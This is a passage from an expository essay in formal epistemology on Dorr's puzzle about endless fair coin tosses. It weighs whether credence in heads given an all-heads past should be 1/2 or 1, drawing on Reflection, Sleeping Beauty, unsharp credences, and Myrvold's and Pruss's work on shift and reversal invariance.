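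The speech resembles violations of Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, but Dorr doesn't rely on that principle because he thinks the objections to it are decisive. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) explains the principle as a requirement to treat your future self as an expert. Your present credence in something, supposing that your later credence in it will be r, should be r. Briggs collects six types of counterexample. In one, from David Christensen, you know that you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% confident of it already. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget what you had, remembering only that you have spaghetti at 10% of your dinners. You should not lower your confidence that you are having spaghetti to 10% while it is in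 front of you.

Dorr's speaker explicitly rules out drugs and forgetting, so neither excuses the speech. But Briggs's repaired principle doesn't establish UPDATING either. It applies only to someone who is certain that she will conditionalise on true evidence, which means that her new credences will be her old ones conditional on what she has learnt. Someone who rejects UPDATING expects to change her view of 11 October without learning anything about the coin, so she can deny that the principle applies to her.

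Betting arguments don't help either. Suppose you make a bet about 11 October on the 1st and an opposing bet on the 21st, both void unless one of the two hypotheses is true. You will lose money if either hypothesis is true and break even otherwise. In the standard argument, which Briggs sets out, a further bet spreads the loss over every outcome, and the guaranteed loss is proportional to your credence in the condition. Here that credence is 0, so nobody can guarantee that you lose anything. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further and denies that violating Reflection exposes anyone to a sure loss, even in ordinary cases. The case for UPDATING therefore depends on how irrational the speech sounds. Dorr accepts this, and says it is clearer that something is wrong with the speech than what is wrong with it.

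### A gong that rings once

CONSTANCY assumes that nothing in your evidence sets today apart in a way that matters. Dorr tests this assumption by adding a gong that rings exactly once in all of history. The coin is fair, the gong is equally likely to ring on any day, and the two are independent. He describes two ways to assign chances that seem to fit this description:

- Coin first: start with chances for the coin's results, then add the gong. Given an endless run of heads, the gong is as likely to ring on any one day of the run as on any other. By the reasoning about K0, K1 and the rest, the chance of heads on the day of the gong, given heads on every later day, is 1.
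- Gong first: start with chances for the day of the gong, then add the coin. The toss on that day is independent of all the others, so the same conditional chance is 1/2.

Perhaps only one of these hypotheses about the chances should be called "independent", but Dorr thinks the label matters little. Both are coherent, and if you believe in objective chances, you should think there is a fact about which of them, if either, is true.

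Now suppose you have just heard the gong. If you are certain of the coin-first hypothesis about the chances, Cr(H|F) is 1. If you are certain of the gong-first hypothesis, it is 1/2, and if you are undecided, it is in between. So the argument for ONE fails if you give the gong-first hypothesis any credence. The faulty premise is CONSTANCY, because your evidence today is that the gong has just rung, and tomorrow it will be that the gong rang yesterday.

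This is a large concession, because the same trouble arises if your evidence includes any qualitative feature you think might belong to today alone. An ordinary day has plenty of these, such as the exact wording of a conversation or the pattern of clouds at noon. To remove them, Dorr supposes that your part of the universe repeats itself endlessly in both directions, so that everything you could have evidence about recurs, except the coin. He even lets the cycle last a single day, so that your evidence is the same every day and CONSTANCY is hard to deny.

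The argument then depends more heavily on UPDATING. A critic could object that in a world like this you lose evidence every night, because you wake up without yesterday's memories, and that nobody has to defer to a future self who has forgotten things. Dorr replies that the forgotten details have nothing to do with the coin. It is hard to see how losing irrelevant evidence, unlike losing relevant evidence, could give you a reason to expect mistakes.

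The reply is good, but the October speech is somewhat less persuasive because its speaker keeps track of the date, which someone whose evidence is the same every day cannot do. Such a person can still talk about "ten days from now", but once that day has passed she won't be able to tell which day she meant.

### The 2008 handout and Sleeping Beauty

An earlier version of the argument appears in *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief* (Dorr 2008), a two-page handout for a talk in Oxford. Dorr derives a result about an endless series of coin tosses and a result about Sleeping Beauty from the same principle of coherence over time. The principle is that your earlier credence in a proposition, supposing the evidence you will have later, should equal your later credence in it, supposing the evidence you had earlier. The self-locating version adjusts the wording for the time that has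 passed, so "I will wake up tomorrow" becomes "I woke up today".

For the original Sleeping Beauty problem, the derivation runs as follows:

1. On Sunday, her credence in heads is 1/2.
2. It is still 1/2 on the supposition that tomorrow she will have the evidence she in fact has on Monday, since she expects that evidence whichever way the coin lands.
3. By the coherence principle, her credence in heads on Monday is 1/2, on the supposition that yesterday she had her Sunday evidence.
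4. That supposition amounts to its being Monday. So her credence in heads, given that it is Monday, is 1/2.
5. Her credence in heads, given that it isn't Monday, is about 0, because she wakes on Tuesday only after tails.
6. She is not certain that it is Monday.
7. Her credence in heads is therefore less than 1/2.

This contradicts the halfers but doesn't establish the thirders' exact figure of 1/3. To reach that figure, she must also be as confident that it is Monday as that it is Tuesday, given tails.

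In the handout's version of the coin case, your life is endless in both directions and your evidence is the same every day. The handout compares runs of heads that go on forever with runs that have always been going on, leaving out the history in which every toss is heads. Because the evidence never changes, the handout uses the coherence principle where the later argument uses UPDATING and CONSTANCY together. A separate premise is that you have positive credence in each kind of run, conditional on there being a run of one kind or the other. It follows that your credence in heads today is 1, given heads on every day from tomorrow on and tails at some earlier time. The same holds with past and future exchanged.

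Anyone who accepts the handout's principle in full generality therefore has to reject the halfer view of Beauty and, given the positivity premise, accept something very like ONE. But a thirder who relies on other reasons can reject the principle, or can accept it and leave credences conditional on null propositions undefined, since the derivation about Beauty doesn't use them. A halfer can reject the principle where someone's memory is erased and still accept UPDATING for the coin. The result about Beauty agrees with chance, since her credence in heads, given that it is Monday, matches the coin's chance of 1/2, whereas ONE departs from the conditional chance that the story fixes. Dogramaci and colleagues show that the self-sampling rule popular among halfers conflicts with chance in Beauty's case, because it makes her more than 50% confident of heads, given that it is Monday, even if nobody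 tosses the coin until Monday night.

Against the thirders, Schwarz argues in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if we accept genuinely diachronic norms, which tie your present beliefs to your earlier ones. He gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads and Monday, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday. Her credence in heads given Monday is then 2/3, so he has to deny line 4.

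Dorr's principle may not be diachronic in this sense. The handout assumes that a rational person has fixed priors, which are her credences before any evidence. Her credences at any time are these priors conditionalised on all the evidence she has at that time. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, use the same framework and note that it also covers forgetting. Dorr shows that, within this framework, the coherence principle is equivalent to a constraint on the priors. Her prior credence that she has evidence A now and will have evidence B tomorrow must equal her prior credence that she had A yesterday and has B now.

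These two propositions can describe the same pair of days and differ only about which of them is today. The constraint is therefore a limited form of indifference about the date, so the argument from indifference and the argument from changing credences are less independent than they seem. A critic of indifference could take this as a reason to distrust the combination of UPDATING and CONSTANCY. But the constraint follows from a view about how rational opinions fit together over time, which gives indifference the support that Dorr found missing.

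The constraint cannot consistently apply both to one person's successive days and to different people on the same day. The handout describes an infinite Yellow Brick Road on which every third house is red. Someone moves the residents around each night so that each of them spends every second day in a red house, and nobody can see the colour of their own house. Treating your own successive days alike gives a credence of 1/2 that you are in a red house, while treating the residents of neighbouring houses alike gives 1/3. The argument about the coin needs only the comparison between successive days.

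## Whether these conditional credences exist, and which symmetry must go

HALF and ONE both assume that Cr(H|P) and Cr(H|F) have values. You could instead take the puzzle as a proof that they don't.

Dorr thinks that this reply would have to apply much more widely. Examples very close to P and F are the main reason for allowing credences conditional on null propositions, so anyone who leaves Cr(H|P) undefined should presumably leave all such credences undefined. They would then have to leave chances conditional on null propositions undefined too. Conditional on B and on the chance of A given B being 1/3, your credence in A should surely be 1/3, even if the chance of B is 0. Allowing the conditional chance but not the conditional credence would restrict the Principal Principle for no good reason. Dorr also wants to keep these conditional chances because they link the chances at different times.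 The chances at noon are the chances at dawn conditional on everything that happened in between, and at dawn the chance of exactly that course of events may have been 0.

Myrvold doubts that we need these conditional credences. In an example he adapts from Thomas Bayes, you throw two balls at random, one after the other, onto a square table one unit wide. If the first lands at distance x from the left edge, the chance that the second lands to the left of it is x. This looks like a chance conditional on a null proposition, since the first ball had probability 0 of landing at exactly x, but you can describe the same process using only ranges. For example, the chance that the first ball lands in the left half of the table and the second lands to the left of it is 1/8. Myrvold also restates the Principal Principle using ranges: your credence in A, given that the chance of A lies in some interval,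 should lie in that interval.

Myrvold's reason for caution is an old paradox about a sphere. Choose a point at random on the earth's surface, and suppose that it lies on the great circle containing the Greenwich meridian. How likely is it to be closer to the equator than to a pole? Half of the circle's length is closer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But about 71% of the earth's surface is closer to the equator, and every point lies on some circle through the poles, which suggests 0.71. You get the first answer by grouping the circle with the circles parallel to it, and the second by grouping it with the other great circles through the poles. There is no reason in the story to prefer either grouping. Myrvold accepts null conditions when the story determines the grouping, as with the positions of the first ball.

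By that standard, P is more plausibly a usable condition than P ∨ HF. P is one of the complete records of the coin's past, which form a natural grouping. The argument from changing credences depends on P ∨ HF, which is not a complete record of either the past or the future.

Dorr later became more sympathetic to leaving the credences undefined. Dorr and colleagues call this "the easy way out" of Builes's paradox and are open to it but not convinced. One of their worries is that credences conditional on propositions with probability 0 seem to make no difference to behaviour. The usual test is to ask what you would believe if you learnt the proposition. But if a trusted friend told you that infinitely many fair coins had produced only finitely many heads, you would conclude that your friend was wrong, because the probability that a friend is mistaken is above 0.

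They also show that such credences can't respect every symmetry. Number infinitely many fair coins and suppose that exactly one landed heads. If rearranging the coins makes no difference to the probabilities, you can swap the even-numbered coins with the odd-numbered ones, so the probability that an even-numbered coin landed heads is 1/2. But another rearrangement moves the even-numbered coins to the odd multiples of 3, and the coins there to the remaining odd numbers. The three groups are therefore equally likely to contain the coin that landed heads, which makes the probability for the even numbers 1/3.

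### A set of probability functions

A defender of HALF can't leave everything undefined, because HALF itself gives two values. They can at most leave undefined the comparisons between P and F, such as Cr(P|P ∨ F). The theory of unsharp credences allows this by representing your state of mind with a set of conditional probability functions rather than a single one. You have a precise credence only where all the functions in the set agree on a number, and that number is your credence. The functions could all give H probability 1/2 given P and given F, but differ on how likely HF is compared with P.

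For a single function that obeys HALF, the ratio of HF to P has to quadruple every day, so the function can't stay the same. A set of functions can. Suppose that their ratios are

..., 1/8, 1/2, 2, 8, 32, ...

with no end in either direction. Multiplying every number by 4 gives the same list again, just as adding 1 to every whole number gives all the whole numbers again. Each function is different tomorrow, but the set is the same. Dorr shows that versions of UPDATING, CONSTANCY and POSITIVITY for sets are therefore consistent with HALF.

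However, there can be no limit to how much the functions differ. If the set had a largest ratio, quadrupling it would give a ratio outside the set. So some of your functions must make HF more than a billion times as likely as P, and others must do the reverse.

Dorr's main objection is to unsharp credences themselves. He relies on Adam Elga's argument that people with unsharp credences can act reasonably over time only if, in effect, they choose one credence function from the set and follow it. It is then hard to say how they differ from people who have that function as their credences. Dorr compares the theory to an ethicist who, when asked whether you should join the Resistance or care for your ailing mother, postulates a new kind of action that combines the two and has none of the drawbacks of a compromise.

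*Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) suggests that if the set is a list of candidates for the one correct probability function, each candidate must respect the symmetry separately. No function that obeys HALF and POSITIVITY can do that for shifts. The reply therefore has to treat the set as a direct description of how you are disposed to act, and Dorr finds the theory inadequate when the set is read that way.

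Unsharp credences don't help with the argument from indifference either, because every function that obeys HALF still assigns a credence of exactly 1/2, conditional on F, to today being the last tails day.

### Limits over longer and longer stretches

Myrvold constructs conditional probabilities that obey HALF, so we can see exactly where they break shift invariance. Let today be day 0. For each n, Myrvold replaces every proposition with what it implies about the tosses from day −n to day n. P becomes "heads on each of the n days before today", and F becomes "heads on each of the n days after today". These have positive probability, so the ratio formula works. The conditional probability is the limit of the ratio as n grows.

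The reduced version of P has probability 1/2^n and the reduced version of HP has probability 1/2^(n+1). The second is half the first for every n, so Pr(H|P) = 1/2. In the same way, Pr(H|F) = 1/2.

Next, take P ∨ HF. The reduced P has probability 1/2^n again, and the reduced HF has half of that. Both are true with probability 1/2^(2n+1), which becomes negligible by comparison as n grows. P is therefore twice as likely as HF, and their probabilities given P ∨ HF are 2/3 and 1/3. For HP ∨ F, the extra head is in the other run:

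| Supposition | Run of heads in the past | Run of heads in the future |
|---|---|---|
| P ∨ HF | P: 2/3 | HF: 1/3 |
| HP ∨ F | HP: 1/3 | F: 2/3 |

If you move everything in the first row forward by a day, P becomes HP and HF becomes F, which gives the second row. Shift invariance requires the numbers to stay the same, but the second row swaps them.

The reason is that the stretches of days are centred on today. Myrvold calls his choice "frankly arbitrary" and notes that other limits give other values. If you centre the stretches on tomorrow, for example, Pr(H|P) is still 1/2, but the ratio of HF to P is 1/8 instead of 1/2. If you centre them on yesterday, the ratio is 2. Taking one function for each possible centre gives exactly the set of ratios listed above, so these functions are an example of a shift-invariant set with no shift-invariant member.

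Myrvold thinks that which symmetry we should give up may depend on what the coin represents. If it is an idealisation of a long but finite series of tosses, shifts are not symmetries of the real series, and we need not insist on shift invariance. If the series is endless, he thinks breaking independence is no less irrational than breaking shift invariance. His preferred solution is to condition only on propositions with positive probability, which preserves both independence and shift invariance. You can still say that heads today has probability 1/2 given heads on the last n days, for any finite n.

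This solution has little downside if you only want conditional probabilities to describe the coin. Myrvold points out that Pr(H|P) could be 1/2, 1 or any other value without changing the probability of any set of histories. To find the probability that the coin's past belongs to some collection and that today's toss is heads, you average the probability of heads over the pasts in the collection. P is a single past with probability 0, so the value of Pr(H|P) doesn't affect the average. He thinks two physical theories that differ only in such values are the same theory in different words.

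This weakens the case for HALF. In the ordinary mathematical sense, independence requires a conditional probability of 1/2 only for *almost all* pasts, meaning all but a collection with total probability 0. It doesn't follow that the probability is 1/2 for the past in which every toss was heads. But this definition of independence doesn't support ONE either, and Dorr would not accept that the choice is only a matter of wording, because he thinks there are facts about chances conditional on null propositions.

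In the preprint *An Eternal Con*, McCutcheon (2019) criticises Dorr's arguments for ONE and part of Myrvold's reply. Its keywords include the Reflection Principle and countable additivity.

### Reversing the order of the days

Alexander Pruss published a related theorem in 2015 about reversing the order of the tosses. You can reverse the sequence around a day, so that yesterday and tomorrow change places, or around a midnight, so that today and tomorrow do. Pruss proves that no conditional probability function can make Pr(H|F) equal to 1/2 and also keep conditional probabilities the same when you reverse every proposition involved.

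If credences are invariant under reversals, P and F must be equally likely given P ∨ F, because reversing around today swaps P and F and leaves P ∨ F unchanged. Each then has a probability of at least 1/2 given P ∨ F, which establishes POSITIVITY. Reversing around today sends day n to day −n, and then reversing around tonight's midnight sends day −n to day n + 1, so the two reversals together move everything forward by a day. Anyone who accepts invariance under reversals must therefore also accept shift invariance, and Dorr's argument applies.

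A shorter argument starts by reversing the order of the tosses around tonight's midnight. This swaps HP and F, so they are equally likely given that one of them is true. P and F are equally likely in the same sense. So HP is as likely as P, and Cr(H|P) = 1.

Pruss takes the 1/2 to be obvious and concludes that these functions can't model the coin properly. A defender of ONE can accept the theorem and give up the 1/2. A defender of HALF has to say that your credences about the coin depend on the direction of time or on where you are in time.

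### Two kinds of shift invariance

Invariance can mean two things for conditional probabilities, and Pruss (2013), in *Invariance of Popper functions under symmetries*, separates them. Applied to shifts, they are:

- Weak invariance: the probability of A given B stays the same when you shift both A and B.
- Strong invariance: the probability of A given B stays the same when you shift A alone, provided that A and its shifted version both entail B.

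Myrvold's shift invariance is the weak kind. From the strong kind, you can infer ONE in two lines, without POSITIVITY:

1. Moving F back by a day gives HF, and both entail F. So Cr(HF|F) = Cr(F|F) = 1.
2. Therefore Cr(H|F) = 1. Moving P forward by a day gives Cr(H|P) = 1 in the same way.

This won't persuade a defender of HALF, because strong invariance makes F and HF equally likely conditional on F, which Dorr refused to assume in the argument from events of the same qualitative type.

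Pruss (2020), in *Non-classical probabilities invariant under symmetries [corrected]*, proves that strong invariance is consistent. There are strongly shift-invariant conditional probabilities for the endless sequence of tosses, defined conditional on any possible set of histories. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that these probabilities match those of a fair coin, since a function that assigned probability 1 to heads on every day would also be shift invariant. But you can choose the shift-invariant probability function that the proof starts from. To get a suitable one, you can extend the coin's usual probabilities to all sets of histories and then average the result over all shifts in a finitely additive way. So ONE is consistent with giving every finite run of tosses its ordinary probability.

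Strong invariance under shifts is incompatible with strong invariance under swapping heads and tails on a given day. Let T be "tails today". F divides into HF and TF. Shift invariance makes HF certain given F. Swapping today's result turns HF into TF, so swap invariance makes TF certain given F as well. The two conditional probabilities would then add up to 2, but they must add up to 1. Pruss shows that each symmetry is possible without the other.

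Swapping today's result also gives a short argument for HALF. The swap does not affect F, which concerns only later days, so it turns HF into TF. HF and TF are therefore equally likely given F, and Cr(H|F) = 1/2. This argument needs only weak invariance, which is an advantage over the two-line argument for ONE.

Thomas Armstrong claimed in 1989 that weak and strong invariance are equivalent, but Pruss (2013), in *Two Kinds of Invariance of Full Conditional Probabilities*, proves that they are not, with shifts of the whole numbers as a counterexample. Monod (2025), in *Conditional means, vector pricings, amenability and fixed points in cones*, also notes Armstrong's confusion and the counterexample.

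Reversing a proposition twice gives back the original, so even weak invariance makes a proposition and its reversal equally likely. Shifts are different because repeated shifting may never give back the original. In that case, weak invariance allows each shifted version to be half as likely as the one before, as HF is half as likely as F according to HALF.

Someone who uses this freedom to combine HALF with weak shift invariance must give up POSITIVITY and treat either the past or the future as infinitely favoured. Pruss constructs a similar bias in a lottery with a ticket for every integer. His probabilities are weakly invariant, and any two tickets are equally likely under them. Yet given that the winner is either a negative number or one of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, the probability that it is negative is 0. In 2013 Pruss found weak invariance the more intuitive of the two conditions,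 but in the later paper he argues that it doesn't capture what we mean by symmetry, because nobody would call this lottery fair.

### Pasts that never repeat

If ONE held for every possible past, your conditional credences would be incoherent. Two complete histories that differ only in today's toss have the same past, so given that past, you would have to be certain of heads and also certain of tails.

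Dorr's argument doesn't work for patterns that never repeat. Let σ be a pattern that assigns heads or tails to every day, counting from today. Pσ is the proposition that the past tosses match σ, and Fσ is the proposition that the future ones do. Moving σ by a day changes nothing if σ is heads every day, but it gives a different pattern if σ never repeats. In that second case, CONSTANCY still says that your credences about σ, described from today, should be the same tomorrow. But UPDATING now links today's credences about σ with tomorrow's credences about the moved pattern, so the two premises no longer force the credence up to 1, and it can be 1/2.

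A non-repeating past also works as a calendar, which P does not, because at most one day in any history has exactly that past.

The argument about heads every day also applies to other periodic patterns. Suppose the coin has alternated between heads and tails on every past day. Shifting this pattern by two days leaves it unchanged, so the argument works with two-day steps, given the matching version of POSITIVITY. The argument then implies that you should be certain the alternation continues today.

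Dorr argues that you should have credence 1 that the coin's actual past is one conditional on which your credence in heads today should be 1/2. He assumes that the only alternative to 1/2 is certainty that the pattern continues. If your credences are conglomerable, you should be certain of heads given that the actual past is one of those that would make you certain of heads today. But if the set of such pasts had positive probability, independence would make that credence 1/2. So the set must have probability 0, and so must the set of pasts that would make you certain of tails. ONE therefore departs from independence only in cases that you are certain are not actual.

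The non-repeating patterns leave a different problem. How likely is Fσ compared with Pσ? Dorr defines

r(σ) = Cr(Fσ|Pσ ∨ Fσ) / Cr(Pσ|Pσ ∨ Fσ).

This ratio can't be 1 for every pattern. If you shift σ by a day, so that its result for tomorrow becomes its result for today, Fσ has one toss fewer to match and Pσ has one more, so the ratio quadruples. A ratio of 1 is natural for heads every day, because that pattern is the same in both directions. But a typical pattern has no day from which it looks the same in both directions, and Dorr knows of no principle for deciding how far to shift it to make the ratio 1.

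One response is that rationality permits many choices of r. People who accept unsharp credences can represent a credal state by a set of functions that includes one for every acceptable r. The problem is hardest for philosophers such as Roger White, who reject both permissiveness and unsharp credences. They have to say which r is correct, or explain why we can't know it or why there is no fact about it. Defenders of HALF face the same problem if they want a credence for every such comparison. Myrvold avoids it by leaving these credences undefined.
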